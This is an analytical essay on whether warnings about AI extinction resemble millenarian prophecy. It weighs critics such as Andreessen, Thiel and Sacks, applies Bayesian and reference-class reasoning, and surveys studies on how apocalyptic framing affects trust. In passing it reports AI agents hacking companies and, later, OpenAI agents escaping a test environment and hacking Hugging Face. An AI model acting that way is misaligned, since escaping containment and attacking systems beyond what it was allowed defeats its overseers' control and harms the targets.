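The best-known version of this argument comes from Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that concern about AI risk had become a cult with "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". He mentioned the Peoples Temple, whose members died at Jonestown, and the Manson Family, and concluded that the beliefs of people in such a cult should not decide the future of law and society.

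The charge soon reached the White House. In June 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, complained of a "doomer cult". He meant people who want restrictive regulation and expect AI to destroy too many jobs, according to Struyk's *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*. Dario Amodei had just warned that unemployment might reach 20%, which would mean a severe recession but not the end of the world. In September 2026 Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). A week later, in a post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he wrote that "the same people" who had predicted mass death from global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us".

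Issues & Insights, an American editorial page, made the argument from past failures most directly in *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). The editorial appeared on 11 September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. It sets his warning beside quotations from the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and, on oil, President Jimmy Carter. Issues & Insights says it would worry more if it had not heard "countless predictions" of this kind before.

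Three of the four quotations look different in their original form. The editorial opens with Coxon saying that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade", but he posted that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could", which the editorial quotes further down. In 2018 Thunberg shared an article about a climate scientist's views, in which five years was the deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not a date for extinction. Carter said in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s if consumption kept growing by 5% a year, but the editorial omits the condition. Only Ehrlich's prediction that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the 1970s was as unqualified and as wrong as the editorial suggests.

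An undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies makes a more careful version of this argument in *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay posted on a forum for effective altruists. The essay compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. It argues that because predictions of the end have such a bad record, anyone who makes a new one must show how it differs and why the difference makes it believable. The author thinks climate scientists can do this but AI researchers can't, and is 95% sure that the parallel with religion should reduce the credibility of AI warnings somewhat, but is unsure by how much.

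### How far the resemblance goes

Andreessen tries to establish the resemblance by quoting Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and adding his own words in brackets. In the definition, dramatic events change the world, but the events he adds are bans on AI and air strikes on data centres, meant to "prevent AI" and so stop the world from changing. The definition ends with a purified world in which believers are rewarded. In Andreessen's version, that world is one with "AI bans", which is the world as it was a few years ago, and the reward is that people admit the believers were right.

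These changes remove most of what made the definition fit Norman Cohn's sects. An ordinary campaign against a dam or a motorway would fit the altered version nearly as well. In his own essay, Andreessen promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love" and describes a possible "spiral up to a material utopia". These passages fit the definition he quotes better than the rest of the essay does.

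Thelot and Robert Geraci found better parallels, but, as earlier sections showed, the closest ones are in the writings of people who look forward to the change. People who warn about AI resemble millenarians in some ways, such as having a small community with founding texts, and differ in others, above all in not promising a kingdom. So the first premise is true of some speakers and some features. An argument that applies it to "AI warnings" in general is wrong, though a critic can fix this by naming the speaker and the feature.

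### A record with no survivors

The second premise, that past predictions have all failed, is true of the religious prophecies. The promised kingdom has not come on any of the dates that prophets set. Critics usually extend the premise to predictions of extinction, but there the record of failure is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* points out that nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out. Any record that people can examine will therefore contain only failed predictions of extinction.

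An invented example shows how much this matters. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each of which hears ten warnings of extinction in the course of its history, and suppose that every warning concerns a danger with a real 10% chance of killing everyone. The number of planets that survive all ten is

1,000 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 349.

On each of those 349 planets, a critic can truthfully write that all ten predicted extinctions failed to happen. The warnings were still sound, and on the other 651 planets extinction left no critics alive.

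Survival is still evidence, as it was for John Leslie's prisoner in front of the firing squad. If all the warnings had been nonsense, all 1,000 planets would have survived. A record like ours is therefore about 2.9 times as likely if the warnings were nonsense as if each carried a 10% risk, which is a moderate reason to favour the sceptics. The same record is overwhelming evidence against prophets who were 90% certain each time, since a planet facing ten 90% risks would have one chance in ten billion of surviving. Past failures count heavily against confident prophets such as William Miller, and much less against moderate estimates such as Evan Hubinger's.

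Everyone alive today has survived every illness they ever had, but we don't dismiss doctors' warnings, because we can check them against what happened to other patients. We have no similar cases against which to check warnings of human extinction. The nearest substitute is warnings of disasters that leave survivors, and some of these have been accurate. In 2002 the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* ran a series explaining how a hurricane could overwhelm the city's levees, and three years later Hurricane Katrina did so and killed more than a thousand people. Such cases show that experts are sometimes right about danger, but not how well anyone can predict extinction.

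### Where a belief comes from

The third premise moves from the content of a belief to its source. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of how somebody came to hold it. August Kekulé, a nineteenth-century chemist, said that he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical ideas, but chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves.

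The origin of Kekulé's idea would matter a great deal if he had offered nothing else to support it. When the origin of a belief is also its only support, showing that the origin is unreliable takes the support away. Dorothy Martin's followers, for example, had only her messages as grounds for expecting a flood. Similarly, someone who expects an AI catastrophe mainly because all their friends do should become less confident on learning that the friends got the idea from one another. They would have learned that they never had much reason to expect a catastrophe, not that one is less likely to happen.

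*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* uses this point properly in one place. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10% from AI and about 0.1% from climate change. According to the essay, his main evidence was a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2061. If Ord is relying on the researchers' expertise, it is fair to ask how accurate their forecasts have been.

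The essay's evidence about those forecasts is old. It cites a 1973 British government report on the field's disappointments and a Japanese project that began in 1981, cost $850 million and ended quietly in 1992. More recent forecasters have often erred in the other direction. The contrast with climate science also proves less than the essay claims. All 17 published climate models it mentions correctly projected warming, and 10 came close to the observed rate. That is an excellent record on temperature, but it doesn't test a prediction about the end of civilisation. To make such a prediction, climate scientists and AI forecasters both have to extrapolate from something they can measure to a disaster nobody has seen.

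Critics sometimes concede that the origins of the warnings aren't enough to dismiss them. Andreessen writes that it "isn't sufficient" to identify the actors and impugn their motives. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published Andreessen's essay with his own notes in the margin, thinks there is no plausible way for AI to kill everybody, but he objects that shouting "cult" at people who warn of it doesn't answer their question. Matthew d'Ancona's *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026) uses the word "cult" about the company while calling its staff "the 'good guys' who could kill us all". Jacobs and d'Ancona disagree about the danger, but both treat it as a separate matter from the cult.

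### Arguments about the machines, and how they age

Andreessen does offer some arguments about AI itself. He says that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. But the extinction argument doesn't depend on machines being alive. A chess program doesn't want anything in the ordinary sense, but it will still take your queen. AI agents hacked companies in 2026, and the harm to those companies didn't depend on whether the agents were alive.

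He also asks what would falsify the warnings and how we would know we were entering a danger zone. These are much better questions than whether the people giving the warnings are in a cult, and a warning deserves suspicion if its proponents can't answer them. Since he wrote, some forecasters have tried to answer them by naming levels of AI ability and estimating the probability of reaching each one by a given date.

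Sceptics have a stronger case when they argue about the machines instead of the believers, but their evidence can date quickly. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested AI models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, a game of moving discs between pegs. The models' accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain puzzle size, and many readers concluded that the models couldn't really reason. A month later AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The puzzle results may have been accurate for the models tested, but they were a poor guide to what reasoning systems could do.

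A second paper came from METR, the evaluators who later worked inside Anthropic. In its experiment, published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it had sped them up. Sceptics could reasonably cite this against the idea that AI would soon accelerate its own development. METR's partly redacted report on Anthropic has since supported that idea. The two findings measure different things, but the 2025 experiment is now evidence about little more than the tools of early 2025.

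### Which past warnings to count

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how likely a new one is. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn pointed out that any single thing belongs to many classes at once, and that its chances can look different in each. A warning about AI is a prediction of the end, a worry about a new technology and a statement by technical experts, among other things. The argument from resemblance depends mostly on which of these classes is chosen.

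| Past warnings | What happened | What someone might conclude about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Religious dates for the end | Every date passed | Ignore the warning |
| Ehrlich's famines | Farm yields grew faster than population | Expect people to adapt |
| The Year 2000 problem | Little went wrong, after expensive repairs | Find the fault and mend it |
| Nuclear war | No nuclear attack since 1945, but several close calls | A real danger can last for decades without happening |
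| Pandemics | Covid-19 killed millions | Prepare, because the experts may be right |

Every row is accurate, but the rows support different conclusions. We can roughly measure the difference with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials and we knew nothing else beforehand, he put the chance that it happens next time at (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Suppose 200 religious prophecies have set a date and failed. The rule gives the next one a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%. Now suppose we count only popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, and there have been seven, all false. The rule then gives 1 in 9, or about 11%.

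The two answers differ by a factor of more than twenty only because they use different lists of cases. The 11% is still not a reliable estimate of the danger from AI, because Laplace's rule assumes that the cases are alike and starts by treating every rate of success as equally plausible, which gives the end of the world a high starting probability.

The seven predictions roughly follow *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay in Palladium. His history begins after the First World War, when politicians and writers became convinced that modern weapons would end civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. After 1945 people feared that nuclear explosions would destroy everything, then that fallout would poison the whole earth, then that soot from burning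 cities would block the sun. Later fears were of overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

Landau-Taylor finds a common sequence in these episodes. First, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then offer vivid scenarios in which this happens within a decade or two, based on looser assumptions that they take care to state. Activists, journalists and film-makers repeat the scenarios but leave out the assumptions. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the catastrophe and then loses interest. By then, generally no one has refuted the original argument.

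This is a stronger case than Andreessen's, partly because it doesn't rely on the religious comparison. Landau-Taylor thinks millenarian movements only "rhyme a little bit" with fears about technology, since the movements expected a permanent utopia, not destruction. He doesn't claim the pattern proves the fears false. He says each prediction has to be judged on its technical merits, and that in every case so far people have leapt from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". Anyone who warns that superintelligence is near should be able to show the steps between the two.

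However, the history he cites doesn't fully fit his conclusion. Baldwin was wrong about civilisation but right that bombers would devastate European cities, and a listener who had dismissed him would have been badly prepared for 1940. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving pollution, but he also says that governments in most rich countries mandated the improvements. People who feared pollution had demanded those laws. If people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't come, the warning still ends up on a list of failed predictions. His dismissal of nuclear winter is also open to dispute, since Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

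Such lists also depend on who compiles them. Andreessen refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about technologies such as electric lighting, cars and radio. Jacobs asks in the margin whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and if so, where those people are in the archive. The doctor Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson did so in 1925, when they warned American officials that lead in petrol would poison the public. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades anyway, and the lead did poison people.

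Scott Alexander complained about the same habit in a 2024 post, *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument*, which criticized the claim that nobody need fear AI because people once had foolish fears about coffee. (Charles II of England did try to close the coffee houses in 1675, though mainly because he disliked the political talk in them.) Alexander replied that people have also worried about things that then happened, and asked how anyone knows which group AI belongs to. Among the charitable readings he considered was that the coffee story might show that worried people can be wrong, which nobody denies. Another was that it might show they are always wrong, but one example can't establish a rule that has obvious exceptions.

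Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is right about a single example. He is less convincing against a long, fairly collected list. If nine out of ten warnings of a certain kind had failed, that would be a good reason to start out doubting the tenth. But neither the editorial nor the archive includes a count of the warnings that came true.

Trump's phrase "the same people" suggests a narrower reference class, the past predictions of the person speaking. This is often the fairest class to use. If someone has predicted five catastrophes and none has happened, there is some reason to disbelieve their next warning. But this applies only to people who made the failed predictions themselves. Geoffrey Hinton's famous failed prediction was about radiologists, and Ehrlich's predictions of famine don't count against Hinton.

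### How much a resemblance should count

The resemblance can be a reason for doubt without being a strong one. We can work out how strong it is with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability given new evidence, if we know how often such a feature appears in true warnings and in false ones. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose that 10% of serious warnings of disaster are true. Suppose also that 60% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones speak of a total end. After hearing that a warning speaks of a total end, we should put the probability that it is true at

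(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.06 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.07.

The grand language has lowered the probability from 10% to about 7%. Now take a different feature. Suppose that the speaker refuses to name anything that would prove the warning wrong, and that this happens with 10% of true warnings and 70% of false ones. Starting again from 10%, we get

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.01 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.016.

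The probability has fallen to about 1.6%. Both features are "millenarian", but the refusal is much stronger evidence that a warning is false, because it is seven times as common in false warnings as in true ones, while talk of a total end is only one and a half times as common. A critic who counts every resemblance equally will miss this difference.

The calculation can also go the other way. If 70% of false warnings refuse to name a disproof, then 30% do name one, and so do 90% of the true ones. Consider a warning that speaks of a total end but says clearly what would refute it. If the two features are independent, its probability is

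(0.10 × 0.60 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.18,

which is higher than the 10% we started with. So a warning can sound thoroughly apocalyptic and still deserve more belief than the average.

Real features are seldom independent. People who predict a total end also tend to say that it is near, sound frightened and use solemn language, so a critic who lowers the probability separately for each of these is counting much the same thing four times. The result also depends on which warnings we compare. Every warning of human extinction, true or false, predicts a total end, so among those warnings this feature shouldn't change the probability at all.

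Most of the disagreement is about how likely people thought catastrophe was before they considered the resemblance. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), a long-standing sceptic, quotes *AI 2027* on biological weapons and drones under the heading "Really? Really?" and notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. The heading invites readers to find the story absurd, and many will. Someone who starts at 1% and hears talk of a total end should move to about 0.7%, and someone who starts at 33% should move to about 25%. They would still be far apart, and to get any closer they would have to discuss AI itself.

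### Who benefits from the warnings

A related argument is that the warnings serve the AI industry. Andreessen makes it with a story about Prohibition borrowed from economists. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they sincerely thought it wicked, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because it let them sell illegal drink at high prices. In his version, the Baptists are the true believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Vice President JD Vance hinted at the same motive in Paris in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

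Some critics on the left agree about the motive but want different remedies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The science writer Philip Ball thinks the industry has taught the public to see its products as almost magically powerful. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists repeated Coxon's and Hubinger's claims, hardly questioning where they came from, because they assumed that people who make a technology must know best.

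It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive for the warnings. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and investors may well pay more for a company whose product sounds powerful enough to take over the world. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reports one specialist's view that the company's warnings about its own AI are pure hype. A warning should count for less when it comes from a company with an interest in being believed, and if the company would call its models dangerous whether or not they were, its warning is not evidence of danger.

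But a worthless statement isn't evidence for the opposite. If we ignored everything said by people with shares in AI companies, we would still have Bengio's warnings and the older ones from Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Ball says the industry imposed the extinction story, but he also mentions that Bostrom's book came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. According to Palladium, the influence ran the other way, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Amodei and others to found their companies. That is awkward for Yudkowsky, but it hardly suggests that the companies made up the fear to sell chatbots.

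When Coxon left, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," according to The Washington Times (2026). He said executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private, which is the opposite of hype. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, and resigning can make a person famous. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* calls the warnings an "elite boondoggle" through which obscure computer scientists turn themselves into public intellectuals. But a researcher who wanted to profit from the excitement could have kept the job.

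The accusers disagree about the motive. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, accuses Anthropic of being a cult and of campaigning to rig the industry's rules in its favour. A company could contain both believers and schemers, but evidence that its leaders are one weakens the charge that they are the other. Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes as an alleged $1 billion plot. Trump, according to Basu, asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies, which is a good question and counts against the bootlegger theory.

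People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang, who called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), runs the company that sells most of the advanced chips. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile of Sacks, lists AI companies among his firm's investments. Andreessen's firm would lose money if governments stopped AI development. If interest disqualified a speaker, it would disqualify nearly everyone who has both worked on AI and expressed an opinion about it. A better use of the argument is to look for people who speak against their interest. Some of the officials who had dismissed AI safety were reconsidering a year after Vance's speech, Platformer reports, because of what a new model could do. (Its columnist discloses a fiancé who works at Anthropic.)

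### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, uses religion against the warnings by likening some of the people who give them to the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christian tradition expects before the end of the world. He gave four off-the-record lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian* obtained recordings. Thiel said that people in earlier centuries might have imagined the Antichrist as a mad scientist, but that today "the Antichrist is a luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples.

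Thiel starts from the false peace in Paul's letter to the Thessalonians. He thinks a tyrant could win power over the whole world by talking constantly about the dangers of nuclear war, climate change and AI, and offering to prevent them. He accepts that some of these dangers are real, but claims that a world government strong enough to stop them would be at least as bad.

That claim contains a serious political argument that doesn't depend on believing in an Antichrist. Preventing anyone on earth from building a dangerous machine might take a great deal of surveillance, and whoever ran the system might never give it up. OpenAI's leaders said something similar about surveillance in 2023, and Landau-Taylor observes that calls for world government have accompanied every predicted technological apocalypse since the First World War. Defenders of a treaty can reply that governments already inspect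 one another's nuclear sites without a world state.

The figure of the Antichrist makes the warnings harder to defend, because he is supposed to be attractive and seem reasonable. A persuasive warning, or a treaty that works, can therefore look like a sign of his approach. Nothing Yudkowsky could say about AI would then count in his favour. Thiel also knows Yudkowsky better than most critics do, having given large sums to his research institute in its early years.

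Andreessen and Thiel both want AI development to continue, and both describe the people who warn about it in terms taken from Christian prophecy. Andreessen dismisses the warnings because he thinks they come from believers in an apocalypse. But Thiel's own lectures draw on the Book of Revelation, so if a resemblance to millenarian belief were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit his claims too.

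## What apocalyptic framing and false alarms do to credibility

People may be less likely to believe a warning that resembles prophecy, even if the resemblance is a poor reason to disbelieve it. Experiments can help show whether audiences react this way. Commentators often judge a warning by one measure, such as how many people read a post, but a warning can succeed in one way and fail in another, for example by getting wide attention while leading almost nobody to act. People may notice it, worry about the danger, trust the speaker, or give up time, money or votes in response.

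Trust in the speaker is the closest of these to credibility. For AI, it is also the one researchers have studied least.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Lennard makes a similar complaint about technology executives, calling talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". One version of this worry is that alarm about extinction makes people less concerned about biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs.

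*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested that version with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics.

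The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability of causing existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who read them gave ratings 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. These differences are about 7% and 6% of the scale's range.

Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. The second experiment came closest to showing a distraction effect, with readers of the extinction headlines rating the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of those would pass by chance. Once they adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold (P = 0.051). They repeated the measurement in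 the third and largest experiment and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in that experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals stop caring about bias or job losses, at least during a short online experiment. It doesn't cover institutions. People can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited hours and a foundation can't spend the same money twice. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and argue that such speculation is bad for the regulation of present harms. They cite critics who say that proposals like SB 1047, a failed Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, steered American debate towards hypothetical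 dangers. But their review analyses texts, so it can't show where lawmakers' time would otherwise have gone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) fairly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### An hour with Nate Soares

Five headlines are a weak exposure to apocalyptic warnings. An audience at Harvard had a stronger one on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with a moderator, Greg Kestin, for 35 minutes, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

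The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50% to 70%, a move to the next of the seven ranges people could choose from. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it. People also became more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers.

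The audience was unusual because it already put the risk at 50%. AI researchers answering a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares had no control group, and one of them was the speaker. About 180 people attended, and 40 completed the first survey but not the second. If unimpressed people were more likely to leave early, the results would overstate the change. No one presented the same arguments under a gentler title, so we can't tell from this event whether the apocalyptic framing helped or hurt.

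*Effective AI Outreach*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes a smaller effort in which participants read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people are bad at reporting how much a text has changed their minds, and they can often guess which answer the researcher wants.

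### Worry without priority

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely, or 25% of everyone polled, left AI out of their top two. Some of them may think that nothing can be done, or that the danger is decades away. Others may have answered "likely" without thinking much about it.

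The same gap appears among people who reject the warnings. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, 59% agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common theme among those who disagreed was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more. People who gave this reason may just have had different priorities, which doesn't show that they thought the warning was mad.

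Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that might move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

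The researchers suggest three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the test could not distinguish between them. The ranking also shows only which of the six messages people prefer, not how many people each would persuade or how many would write to Congress. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to press for rules against AI risks that include extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to fail.

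Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that describing a real incident might make the danger less abstract. Engagious, a research firm, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports that conservatives now found plausible the future dangers they had earlier taken for scaremongering.

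The result is only suggestive, because Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores and changed other things between the rounds. For instance, the new script included an admission that the risks sounded like Hollywood, which may have disarmed some sceptics. The result does fit the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that nuclear war frightened people in the 1980s partly because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima. In the first round, participants unexpectedly supported the proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to frighten people to win their support for a rule.

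### What nobody has measured

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people trust an AI researcher more or less when the researcher uses extinction language, states a probability such as 10%, or is called a "doomer". Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had no particular speaker, and Kestin and Soares did not ask what people thought of Soares. The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give two groups the same argument, once in plain language and once with talk of humanity's final hour. They could then ask both groups whether the author seemed competent and honest, and let them donate some of their payment to a related cause.

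Polls measure trust more loosely. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, as some of those leaders had warned. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll to mean that most Americans were accepting the leaders' warnings. The Quinnipiac figures suggest that many people share the fear without trusting the leaders who voice it.

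The nearest evidence on how stating uncertainty affects trust comes from statistics on more ordinary subjects. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a single figure, such as an unemployment rate, and others saw it with its margin of error. A numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a vague remark that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. This is mildly encouraging for forecasters who give numbers, but an unemployment rate with a margin of error is very different from a personal guess about human extinction.

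### Gloom about the climate

Climate campaigners have argued for decades about whether frightening people works, and psychologists have tested it. In the best-known study, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) gave 97 students in California one of two versions of an article about global warming. Both opened with the same scientific findings, but one ended with apocalyptic consequences and the other with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. Feinberg and Willer argue that a disaster which strikes innocent people contradicts belief in a just world, and that people can keep this belief by doubting the disaster.

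In a second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences and then watched videos of children threatened by climate change. Those who had unscrambled sentences describing the world as fair became more sceptical of climate change and less willing to change how they lived. This could also apply to AI warnings, because AI extinction would kill innocent people too. But the sample was very small, and the effect depended on what people already believed. The two experiments show that dire messages can backfire, but not that they usually do.

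In a far larger trial, published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. They separately measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort. To measure effort, they gave participants the tedious task of picking certain numbers out of long lists, and paid for a tree to be planted for each page a participant finished.

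Gloomy messages designed to provoke negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by about 12%. But none of the eleven approaches persuaded people to do more of the tedious work, and several led them to do less. If the researchers had measured only sharing, they would have concluded that gloomy messages worked best. Having people write a letter to someone who would read it in the future increased policy support the most, by 2.6%.

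Receiving such a letter seems to do less. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which parents read a letter from an imagined future person, or from a future version of their own child. Among 1,654 participants, neither letter raised support for climate policy or donations to a reforestation charity more than a factual report did.

Health research gives more support to the use of fear. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 articles, covering about 27,000 people, on messages meant to frighten people into doing something, such as having a medical test. On average, these messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw one scored higher on these measures than about 61% of the people who did not. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear made things worse. The messages worked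 better when they told people what they could do, and when the action had to be done only once.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about cancer can book a test and feel better. Most AI warnings call for treaties, pauses or laws, which a reader can support only by voting, protesting or writing to somebody, with no way of knowing whether it helped. The climate experiments are therefore probably the better guide to AI warnings, and they suggest that alarming language will spread well but prompt little effort. However, Billet and colleagues found in their survey that Americans who thought the end of the world was near could still want to act.

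### Expired dates and false alarms

A frightening warning may also damage credibility later, if its date passes without the disaster, and a ten-minute experiment can't measure that effect. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the apocalypse. About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty. Predictions made before 2000 put the disaster an average of 22 years away, and later ones an average of 21, close to the gap Armstrong and Sotala noticed in forecasts of human-level AI.

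Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of failures like this damages trust in climate science, including the parts that are sound. That may well be true, but they counted predictions and did not measure trust. Evidence on how people react to repeated false alarms has to come from dangers that produce many of them.

Tornadoes are ideal for studying the effects of false alarms, since about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes with how often nearby warnings had proved false. In areas with a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) interviewed about 800 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015)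 found that people who thought there had been many false alarms or missed tornadoes trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less inclined to respond to its next warning.

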